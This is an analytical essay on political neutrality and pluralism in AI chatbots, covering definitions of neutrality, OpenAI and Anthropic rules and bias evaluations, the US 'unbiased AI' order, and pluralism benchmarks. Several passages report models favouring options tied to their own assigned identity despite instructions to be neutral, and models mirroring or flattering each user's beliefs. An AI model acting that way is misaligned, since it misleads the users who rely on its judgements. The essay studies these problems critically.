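The leading models don't all agree. Grok, for instance, differed from five other models on several Swedish political issues. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) tested groups of models through ten rounds of training on their own output and found that diversity between models reduced the resulting damage. Such diversity helps only if people use different models. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) warns that if a few models distribute most knowledge, a few dominant institutions will decide what circulates.

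Personalisation could also divide people. A chatbot that follows each user's leaning would tell conservatives and progressives different things, which might make opinion more uniform within each camp and widen the gap between them. The test of ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 US elections found only a small effect of this kind, but a user who openly states a political identity can get very different answers. Peterson notes that older media raised similar worries. After the Second World War, people feared that a few television channels would make everyone alike, and critics of social media fear that it divides people into echo chambers.

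Some convergence is useful. If two residents have read the same accurate estimate of what a library renovation will cost, they can spend their time discussing whether it is worth the money.

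## What a neutral answer would be: proposed tests, company rules and US policy

A company or government that wants neutral chatbots has to define a neutral answer. Most definitions rule out statements like "the policy is a poor one", but they differ on what a chatbot should write instead.

### Five definitions and one street

In the council's survey on closing a shopping street to cars, 70 residents supported the closure for cleaner air and safer crossings, 18 opposed it because of the shops, and 12 because of the walk to the pharmacy. Suppose many of the 18 also say that a trial closure last year halved the shops' takings, but tax records show they stayed the same. A resident then asks a chatbot whether the council should close the street.

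| Definition of a neutral answer | The 12 who need the pharmacy | The false claim about takings |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss it | Get no mention | Goes uncorrected |
| Equal space for and against | Share half the answer with the 18 | May get as much room as the records |
| Space in proportion to support | Get 12% of the answer | Gets more room if more people believe it |
| Space in proportion to evidence | Get room for any obstacle they can document | Gets a correction or no mention |
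| Maximum equal approval | Depends on whether they count as a side | May survive if correcting it would cost approval |

A chatbot that declines to discuss the street doesn't endorse anyone's view, but critics think silence also takes a side. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), treats refusing to discuss a polarizing topic as an implicit endorsement of the status quo. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that inaction favours the stronger side. In this town the status quo and the stronger side are opposed, because the street is open and most residents want it closed. The better objection to silence is that it doesn't help the person who asked.

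To give each side equal space, somebody has to decide how many sides there are. If the chatbot counts two, the 12 share half the answer with the shops. If it counts three, the 12 get a third of the answer, nearly three times their share of the town.

Evidence is a better guide to the takings than popularity is. It also protects the 12, since the distance to the pharmacy is the same however many people mention it. But no record can show how much cleaner the air must be to justify a longer walk. OpenAI combines the two standards, asking models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. That doesn't settle how much attention a popular position with little evidence should get.

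### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes asking people on each side of a controversial topic whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The neutral answer is the one that as many people as possible on each side would approve, with the same percentage approving on every side. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and describes it as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. People can approve an answer without agreeing with it.

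Suppose the council surveys its 70 supporters and 30 opponents about two possible answers.

| | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Residents who approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 49 of 70 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 70 |
| Answer B | 63 of 70 (90%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 78 |

A simple vote would choose B, because 78 residents approve of it, but Stray's rule chooses A. B's extra approval among supporters counts for more in a vote when there are more supporters. If the two sides were the same size, A and B would each have 70% approval overall, and Stray's rule would still choose A.

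Requiring equal approval can rule out an answer that both sides prefer. An answer C with approval from 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents would be more popular with both sides than A, but a strict reading would reject it because the percentages differ. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. That rule seems more sensible, because C would score 80% and win.

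The result also depends on who counts as a side, because the rule protects a minority only if somebody has recognized it as one. A's 21 approving opponents could be all 18 of those worried about the shops and only three of the 12 who need the pharmacy. Suppose 45 of the 70 supporters, 12 of the 18 and eight of the 12 approve another answer, D. With two sides, D's lowest approval is 64%, so it loses to A. With three sides, D's lowest is still 64%, but A's falls to 25%, so D wins.

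The rule could also discourage correcting false claims. If adding "tax records show that takings didn't fall" cut opponents' approval from 70% to 50%, the rule would favour leaving the sentence out. Some opponents might accept a correction if the answer stated their concern fairly, but others wouldn't. Stray concedes that the process won't always give an ideal result and offers it as a default for when there is no more specific knowledge. Tax records are specific knowledge, so it would be reasonable to use them first to establish whether takings fell, and then use approval to judge how the answer treats the remaining disagreement.

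The rule also has practical problems. People who understood it could withhold approval to get an answer more favorable to them. A company couldn't survey a town about every chatbot reply, so it would probably train a model to predict approval, and those predictions would sometimes be wrong.

Stray considers and rejects a simpler test, that a neutral chatbot shouldn't change anyone's mind. In an experiment from early 2024 by Potter and colleagues, conversations with several language models made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could keep adjusting a model until the shift was zero. But the model would then keep people from changing their minds, even for good reasons. In the street example, it might hide the tax records from a resident who would have switched sides after seeing them. Stray therefore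 thinks that a shift towards one candidate doesn't by itself prove bias, and that it matters how the chatbot produced the shift.

### Is full neutrality possible?

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Their philosophical argument is that every available response involves a position. A moderate view is still a view, inaction has consequences, and even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. They add that nobody could verify that a system was neutral, because that would require either predicting the consequences of its responses or knowing what the developer intended.

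They also argue on technical grounds that people with opinions produce the training text and rate the answers, and that a model that is neutral on average could still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

These arguments aren't equally strong. The point about moderates counts against a chatbot that recommends closing the street at weekends, but not against one that describes what each group wants. The point about verification shows only that people couldn't be sure a chatbot was neutral. The argument from values is harder to answer, because even a fair description has to leave something out. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already accept its underlying values.

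The paper's practical conclusion is milder than its title. It follows the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree and lists eight ways to approximate neutrality.

| Approximation | What it involves | A cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | The user may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | Giving a related fact instead | The fact may look like an endorsement |
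| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Somebody decides which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality | Treating all users and similar topics alike | Users get less personal help |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own bias | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | Publishing a model's general leanings | Informed users can still be swayed |
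| Neutrality through diversity | Having many chatbots with different biases | Most current models lean the same way |

Some of these proposals are incompatible, since a chatbot can't give everyone the same answer and also match each user's bias. Calling bias-matching "neutrality" seems a stretch, because every user would get a one-sided answer, and users who never compared answers wouldn't find out.

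Fisher and colleagues also chose a suitable approach for each set of questions, then tested whether models took it. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of political opinion questions, as they wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where they wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o labelled the answers, including its own, and its labels agreed with human checks only 75% of the time. The models are also long out of date, so the test is more useful as an illustration than as a ranking.

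### What OpenAI counts as a failure

On factual questions, OpenAI tells its models to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, they should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But they should clearly call slavery and genocide wrong, because these violate fundamental human rights. Someone therefore has to decide which moral questions are still open. Abortion is a hard case, because people on both sides believe a fundamental right is at stake.

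In the rulebook's examples, a model can fail by giving too much opinion or too little. It fails if it tells someone choosing a dog that adoption is "often considered the better choice" and then lists only reasons to adopt. It also fails if it replies "this is a complex question" when someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved answer on raising taxes for the wealthy gives one paragraph to supporters and one to opponents, but doesn't mention people who think the question should be about taxing land or inheritance instead.

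These are defaults, and a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can override them. In one example, a company tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so a user who asks for the model's view gets an argument against the policy. OpenAI approves of this answer, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It is stricter about its own product, ChatGPT, where outside customization must not introduce biases or omissions that would undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

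These rules come from the October 2025 version. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a resident who asks *why* the trial closure halved the shops' takings is relying on such a premise.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) also describes a test of the company's models, based on the aim that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the test used about 500 prompts on about 100 topics, worded from five ideological perspectives. An automated grader checked the replies for personal opinions, emotional escalation, one-sided coverage where several views were warranted, dismissal of the user's view, and refusals without good reason.

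GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of the older models GPT-4o and o3. MediaPost reports that refusals and dismissals were rare.

This test can catch a chatbot that argues for closing the street and leaves out the shops. It is less likely to catch one that covers clean air and the shops but omits the pharmacy, because that answer already presents two sides. The grader also has to judge when several sides are "warranted", which is often part of the dispute.

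### What Anthropic counts as a failure

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be even-handed by default, to avoid volunteering political opinions, and to represent several perspectives where people have reached no empirical or moral consensus. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic put similar guidelines into Claude's system prompt, its standing instructions, including one about passing the "Ideological Turing Test". eWeek's *Anthropic* explains that a model passes if it describes a political view so accurately that people who hold the view agree with the description. The test resembles Stray's proposal, but it concerns how well a model describes each view, not how it combines them in one answer.

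Anthropic's own evaluation uses pairs of opposing requests, such as one to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and one to argue that it weakens healthcare. A model fails on even-handedness if it writes a detailed case for one side and a thin or reluctant one for the other. The evaluation also measures how well models acknowledge opposing perspectives and how often they refuse. According to Fortune, the even-handedness scores in November 2025 were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

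Claude graded the answers, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one of the replies was neutral and seemed helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. In effect, the graders defined neutrality differently, since GPT-5 could accept staying out of the argument as fair, while Claude treated it as a failure to help one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

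A larger gap is that the evaluation tests only whether a model will argue for either side on request. Pradhan and colleagues found that models can do this almost perfectly and still lean towards their own choice when a user asks for advice. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against closing the street, get full marks, and then tell every undecided resident to support the closure. Equal treatment of paired requests is also a poor goal where the evidence is one-sided. If a chatbot wrote equally convincing essays arguing that the shops' takings fell and that they didn't, one of the essays would mislead its readers.

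### Giving AI judges a definition

Perhaps evaluators would agree more if they all had the same written definition. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gives some idea of how much this helps. Elon Musk's company xAI offered Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. The study covered 1,394 politicians who had served in government and had an article in both encyclopaedias. Four models (Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek) rated each article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

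The prompt included the audit's definition of neutrality, based on Wikipedia's rules. On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, and Wikipedia those from socially liberal ones.

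The four judges all rated the same encyclopaedia as more biased, but they differed on how much bias there was. Using the same definition, DeepSeek rated 87% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. All four gave the same rating to just 24% of the articles. A developer could therefore get a good score by choosing a lenient judge.

The researchers worried that Wikipedia's own definition might favour Wikipedia, so they removed it from the prompt and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles. The models gave the same rating 86% of the time. This is reassuring about the comparison, but it also suggests that the definition had little effect and that the models relied largely on an idea of neutrality they already had. Removing the definition may not explain all of the 14% that changed, because a model can rate the same article differently on a second try.

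The judges would also have struggled to check whether an article presented all significant viewpoints, the requirement that matters most for minority views. They saw one article at a time, so they would have had to rely on their own knowledge to notice a missing viewpoint. A model might know about a controversy that is missing from the page on a US senator, but it is less likely to know about one involving a little-known minister. No one had compared the ratings with those of human readers, who might have noticed different omissions.

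### Telling a model to be neutral

If defining neutrality for a judge has little effect, asking a model to be neutral may have little effect too. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested this with a bias unrelated to party politics. In one experiment, the researchers posed as an executive hiring a marketing manager and asked for ratings of a candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave an average of 5.17 out of 7 to a candidate who praised GPT and 4.98 to one who praised Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it reversed its preference, giving 5.05 to the candidate who praised GPT and 5.12 to the one who praised Gemini.

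In 12 tests of this kind, which also covered security software and medical chatbots, ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the option that matched the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers repeated six of the tests with an added instruction to be "neutral and unbiased". The bias was unchanged in five and slightly smaller in the sixth, and the overall figure was 64.9%.

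By contrast, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that a small change to the prompt made many models' political answers seem more neutral to users. Both results can be true because readers can see the arguments a model adds, but not a preference that shows up only across many answers. An executive who saw one candidate rated 5.17 couldn't know that praise for another chatbot would have lowered the rating. The models in this study are old, and larger ones may follow the instruction better, but a company can't assume that without comparing many answers.

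### The US order on "unbiased AI"

In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets out two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models federal agencies buy. The first is truth-seeking, which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of such a dogma. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

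The White House's Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025. It told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to obtain documentation from vendors. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies.

There is a reasonable case for such a rule. An agency that uses a chatbot to summarize comments on a proposed regulation serves people of every party, so it can fairly ask a supplier whether the product has a political slant, just as buyers set standards for other products. The exception for judgements that users can find out about is also sensible, because it focuses the rule on hidden slant.

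One objection to the order is that the government would judge whether answers are neutral, even though it is a party to many of the disputes they cover. The order's example of a dogma comes from one side of American politics, and another administration could keep the wording but use an example from the other side. The order doesn't set a test or a passing score, so a company that fears losing a contract may avoid whatever the current officials dislike. The two principles can also conflict, since an accurate answer about the effects of a policy may strike officials as partisan. Because companies often sell much the same model to everyone, a rule for federal purchases could also change the answers the public gets.

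Fisher and colleagues, who wrote before the order, warn that US government restrictions on how companies moderate speech may violate the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as individuals. A purchasing condition is easier to defend than a general ban, because a company can decline the contract. Fisher and colleagues prefer policies that promote competition and transparency. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that describes a model's leanings on different types of issue, with separate labels for different countries and languages. They leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

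It seems better for government to require disclosure than to certify neutrality. Disclosure wouldn't remove any slant, and officials could still misuse what they learned. But if a vendor had to reveal that its model gives little space to views held by fewer than a fifth of respondents, an agency could decide not to use it for public consultations, whichever definition of neutrality its officials preferred.

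## Answers that show disagreement, and whether they help

A government agency can ask a supplier about a model's leanings, but a person using a chatbot usually sees only its answer. Some researchers therefore want the answer itself to show that people disagree.

### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a language model could reflect people's differing values. An Overton-pluralistic answer covers every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a view the user requests. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the people in a chosen population would give it.

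In a hypothetical town, 70 of 100 residents want to close a shopping street to cars, 18 oppose the closure because of the shops, and 12 oppose it because of the walk to the pharmacy.

| Form | How a chatbot would respond | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | "Supporters want cleaner air and safer crossings. Some opponents fear for the shops, and others can't walk as far as the pharmacy." | Count how many of the reasonable views it covers |
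| Steerable | When asked to speak for someone who can't walk far: "Keep the street open unless disabled drivers get an exemption." | Compare it with what such residents say |
| Distributional | In 100 separate conversations, it argues for closure about 70 times, for the shops 18 times and for the pharmacy 12 times. | Compare these frequencies with the survey |

The distributional form is a poor remedy for everyday questions because each resident would see only one of the three views, as with training that gives each answer in proportion to its support. Sorensen and colleagues suggest it for other purposes, such as simulating a population or trying out a survey. By contrast, a chatbot that reports "70 of the 100 residents surveyed support the closure" gives the whole split in one answer.

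Preference training may already move models from varying their answers towards covering several views in one answer. Sorensen and colleagues present evidence that it makes a model's answers match the spread of human opinion less well. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that much of the lost variety reappears in longer answers, each combining points that the original model would have spread over several answers.

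### Testing whether a model is pluralistic

Covering many views isn't enough, because a chatbot could invent some of them. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair two measures:

coverage = reasonable views in the answer / all reasonable views

validity = reasonable views in the answer / all views in the answer

If the chatbot gave all three views about the street and added that some residents want a tunnel, which none of them do, its coverage would be 3/3 and its validity 3/4.

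A steerable model passes the test if asking it to answer as a member of a group brings its answers closer to those of real people in that group. Suppose 80% of residents who can't walk far would accept the closure with an exemption for disabled drivers. Half of a model's usual answers accept this plan, but only 10% do when the model is asked to answer as one of these residents. The request moved its answers from 30 points below the real figure to 70 points below. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend asking about subjects on which groups hardly differ, because a model whose answers differ widely between such groups is relying on stereotypes.

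Some models also can't or won't adopt certain views. *POW* (2025) found that most of the models it audited seemed incapable of expressing the perspectives of the authoritarian left or the liberal right. This may have improved. The six models in the 2026 Swedish study usually argued for either side when asked, but that study used proposals from ordinary party politics.

Researchers often test distributional pluralism with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's frequencies and people's. If 70 of the model's 100 answers supported closure, 30 supported the shops and none supported the pharmacy, the distance would be half of 0 + 12 + 12, or 12 points out of 100. That looks like a close match, but the answers omit a view held by 12 residents. Even an exact match can hide errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally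 large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty. Somebody has to decide whether the population is users worldwide, local people, experts or a marginalized group. Opinions also change over time, and copying their current distribution may reproduce the inequalities that shaped it.

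### Benchmark results

In the most detailed test of coverage, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues gave 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60. Participants wrote their own opinions, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their views, and voted on what other participants had written. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct viewpoints. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if that group's average rating was at least 4.

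On gun control, for example, the study found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position. An answer that covered only these two would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its number of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66.

The eight models averaged 0.39. An answer that covered just one viewpoint on every question would score 0.169, so the models typically covered a little more than two. Combining the best answers from all eight models would raise the score only to 0.687. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, which is lower than the 0.524 they would have scored by satisfying only the largest group each time. They included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current chatbots.

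The low scores may also reflect what people take "represented" to mean. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions for an AI judge that estimates these ratings. The judge originally considered whether a user would feel that the *whole* answer represented their view. Under the new instructions, it looked for at least one perspective that matched the user's. For every user, an answer that set out all six positions on gun control could fail the original test but pass the new one. The original test seems too strict for an answer that is supposed to include other people's opinions, but the new one might accept an answer that gives the user's view only a single grudging sentence.

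Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with the slant ratings from the Stanford and Dartmouth study. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, perhaps because a bland centrist answer can look neutral while leaving most views out. But the correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

The benchmark *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which combines structured debates with Reddit discussions, found that models overestimate how many viewpoints a text contains. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that models differ greatly in the variety of perspectives they express and in how much prompting changes that variety. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compares outputs with individual people's responses instead of a fixed list of views, which can reveal events, relationships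 and forms of expression missing from the outputs.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed the field and found four eligible studies of Overton pluralism, all of which used a general population as the standard. They found none that compared coverage between countries or measured it separately for a demographic group.

### Several voices instead of one

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the chatbot's single voice with several personas. In its mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher answer the same question, and the user can adjust the number of personas and how much they differ. The paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test the design. It lists choices that designers should study, including whether the personas speak together or in turn, how the screen labels them, which gets the most weight and who selects them. It borrows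 from multiplayer games, in which each player's role gives them only some of the information, and notes that role-playing games typically have three to five active voices.

A single model would usually write all the personas. If all four favoured closing the street, a reader might see agreement among four advisers when there could be little more than one opinion. A Philosopher or an Optimist also might not mention the pharmacy, since these roles describe ways of thinking rather than the people affected. Ghosh and colleagues recognize that a one-sided set of personas could make matters worse. They cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which several AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did.

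### Shares, names and the model's own position

An answer written in a single voice can also show disagreement by stating who holds each view and how many people share it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, or how certain it is, though they noted in 2024 that models struggled with this. Models might also invent the figures, and they have misjudged what groups of Americans think about climate change. The figures should therefore come from a real survey, and the answer should give the survey's date and the population it covered.

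If an answer names a real person or group that holds a view, readers can check whether they do. "The local disability group opposes the closure" is more useful than "critics oppose it", and safer than a quotation from an imaginary wheelchair user.

A chatbot could also disclose its own position: "I lean towards closing the street because of the crossings, and this is the best case against." Pradhan and colleagues' study of advice supports doing this, because it found that models often favoured the side they had chosen without saying so. But a model's description of its position may not match what it does, and that position can change with the user's. A developer could give a more reliable account by testing many answers and publishing the pattern.

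Disclosure might also make people less willing to listen. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues, who found that people resist opposing views less when an AI presents them, partly because they think the AI is less biased. Wrongly believing that a chatbot is neutral could therefore help someone consider the other side. In the British experiment with a campaign chatbot, revealing its aim and instructions halved its effect on opinions. That would be a loss if the chatbot's arguments were sound, but people who can't tell whether they are sound have good reason to want to know its aim.

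Some designers might prefer a chatbot that takes a side on purpose. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* suggests that an opposing chatbot could lead people to question their assumptions, partly because disagreeing with a machine feels less socially risky. But participants trusted the opposing chatbot less and rated its communication as worse.

### Answers tailored to the user

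Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should stop aiming at an average user who may not exist. Training on everyone's ratings can leave a large minority with a style that suits them badly. A personalized chatbot could give some users direct answers and others careful caveats. Gârbacea adds that people who seem satisfied with today's chatbots have had no personalized one to compare them with.

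The argument for tailoring answers works best for style. Nobody is worse off if a nurse gets a technical explanation and a patient gets a plain one. Gârbacea considers tone, length and technical level suitable for tailoring, but says that facts and safety information must stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between, and tailoring them needs safeguards such as user control and exposure to other views.

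Most questions where people might mistake an opinion for a fact involve values. If a chatbot tailored its verdict on the street to each resident, residents would get their own opinions back and learn nothing about the others. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people. Tailoring could still help if it changed only the order of the points in an answer. A resident who can't walk far could read about the pharmacy before the crossings.

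Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, compared models' answers with the separate claims people had made in real discussions. They found that the models covered fewer perspectives once they knew what the user believed. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a model could express every view across its millions of conversations and still mirror each user's own belief. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found on four datasets that training can reduce flattery.

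Gârbacea accepts that personalized chatbots could create filter bubbles, manipulate people and lock them into their current values. But she replies that a uniform chatbot also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the same norms. In one study she cites, extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Both risks are real, but her reply doesn't account for two advantages of uniform answers. A company can't use them to exploit what it knows about one person's fears, and anyone can check them by asking the same question. By contrast, the researchers who tested ChatGPT's memory had to ask through people's own accounts.

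### A two-sided news chatbot

Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, tested a simple kind of balance on 235 people. Their chatbot, Infobot, showed eight headlines about climate change in random order. Four represented mainstream views in favour of climate action. Of the four "alternative" headlines, two mentioned a secret agenda or plot and two objected to climate alarmism. Participants chose at least four headlines, read short summaries and rated Infobot on seven-point scales.

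The first study compared 84 US adults who strongly believed in conspiracy theories in general with 93 who didn't. The second compared 23 people who believed in climate conspiracies with 35 who didn't.

| Average rating | Strong conspiracy beliefs | Weak conspiracy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first study | 5.48 | 4.39 |
| Intention to use it, first study | 5.86 | 4.05 |
| Trust, second study | 5.54 | 4.54 |
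| Intention to use it, second study | 6.09 | 4.91 |

Dubey and colleagues had expected the believers to trust Infobot less. They suggest that people who think the mainstream media ignores their views were pleased to see those views included.

The experiments can't show that the two-sided format produced this trust, because they had no one-sided chatbot for comparison. Believers might have rated any chatbot more highly. In the first study they were also younger and more conservative, and no less likely than the others to accept that people cause global warming. Before using Infobot, participants read that news chatbots "present a balanced selection of news items", so some may have rated that description as much as the headlines.

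People who trusted Infobot also didn't necessarily read it carefully. In the first study, both groups chose a similar mix of articles, but believers spent less time on three of the four mainstream ones. They averaged 13 seconds on one of these, compared with 30 for the other group. They also spent less time on one alternative article, so they may simply have been faster readers or less interested.

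### When balance misleads

Infobot gave half its headlines to the alternative side, although climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are warming the planet. This false balance made the two sides look more evenly matched than the evidence warrants. Shreya Dubey acknowledged the problem in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*, saying that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could "end up legitimising misinformation".

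Giving opposing views equal space can be reasonable for some climate questions. Someone can accept the science and still object to alarmism or to a particular tax. A chatbot could state plainly that human activity is causing warming, then give the competing views on how fast to cut emissions and who should pay. Infobot's headlines put the scientific question and the political one in the same list.

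The definition of a reasonable view doesn't fully prevent false balance either. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A popular falsehood could qualify under the second condition. They allow for extra restrictions, and because they recognize the danger of false balance, they suggest stating each view's support or certainty. But a view's support can differ from its certainty. For example, if an answer reported only how many residents believe the false claim about the shops' takings, the claim would look like an ordinary minority opinion.

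It is reasonable to require strong evidence for factual claims. For questions of value, a sensible minimum is that some real people hold the view and can give reasons for it, though somebody still has to decide whether to include cruel views.

### Longer answers and invented people

Every view added to an answer takes time to read. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that longer answers may be less desirable, and that including one group's perspective can lower another group's approval. A coverage score doesn't account for either problem, because it rises with each reasonable view included. In the gun control example, only about a third of participants held one of the four viewpoints missing from the two-view answer, but explaining all four could triple the answer's length.

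It seems better to state the split in the first sentence and give the reasons below than to hide the other views behind a button. A button would shorten the answer, but people in the interview studies often didn't open a chatbot's sources, and might not open its dissenting views either. "Residents disagree: 70 of 100 support closing the street" is only nine words. Someone who wants a recommendation could still ask for one, and would know it was contested.

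Giving every view equal space can also misrepresent opinion. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

Invented speakers may be least accurate for the people chatbots already serve badly. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that compared four models with survey responses from Egypt and the United States. The models did worse at simulating women, younger people, and people with less education or from a lower social class. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a study in which models imitating 277 professional philosophers produced agreement on subjects where the real philosophers disagree. A panel of invented residents could therefore look diverse but leave out the disagreements among real residents.

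### What researchers have tested on people

Ghosh and colleagues note that developers have mostly evaluated pluralistic systems with automated scores or expert ratings. When researchers did involve ordinary people, they usually didn't measure whether those people understood the disagreement.

| Design | What researchers measured in people |
|---|---|
| Several views in one answer | Whether people felt represented, trusted it or saw a slant |
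| Equal numbers of opposing headlines | Trust, intention to use the chatbot, choice of articles and reading time |
| Several AI voices | Changes of opinion |
| Disclosure of the chatbot's aim | Changes of opinion |
| Stated shares or named holders | Nothing that isolates their effect in a chatbot's answer |
| Answers tailored to political views | Little beyond the slant of the answers people received |

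Measuring whether readers feel represented by an answer or change their minds doesn't show whether they learned what others think or how many people disagree. *Search or Chat?* (2026) uses more relevant measures. It compares how far people expand their arguments and how critically they reason when they learn about a debated topic from a chatbot or from a search engine. But chatbots and search engines differ in many ways, so even a clear difference in results wouldn't show which kind of chatbot answer works best.

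There is better evidence that a bot can broaden a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people. When the researchers introduced the bot as a moderator, the number of distinct arguments rose by 0.33 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.23 in the second. When they introduced it as an ordinary participant, the effect was smaller in the first experiment and undetectable in the second. People may be more willing to take up a missing argument from a moderator than from another participant.
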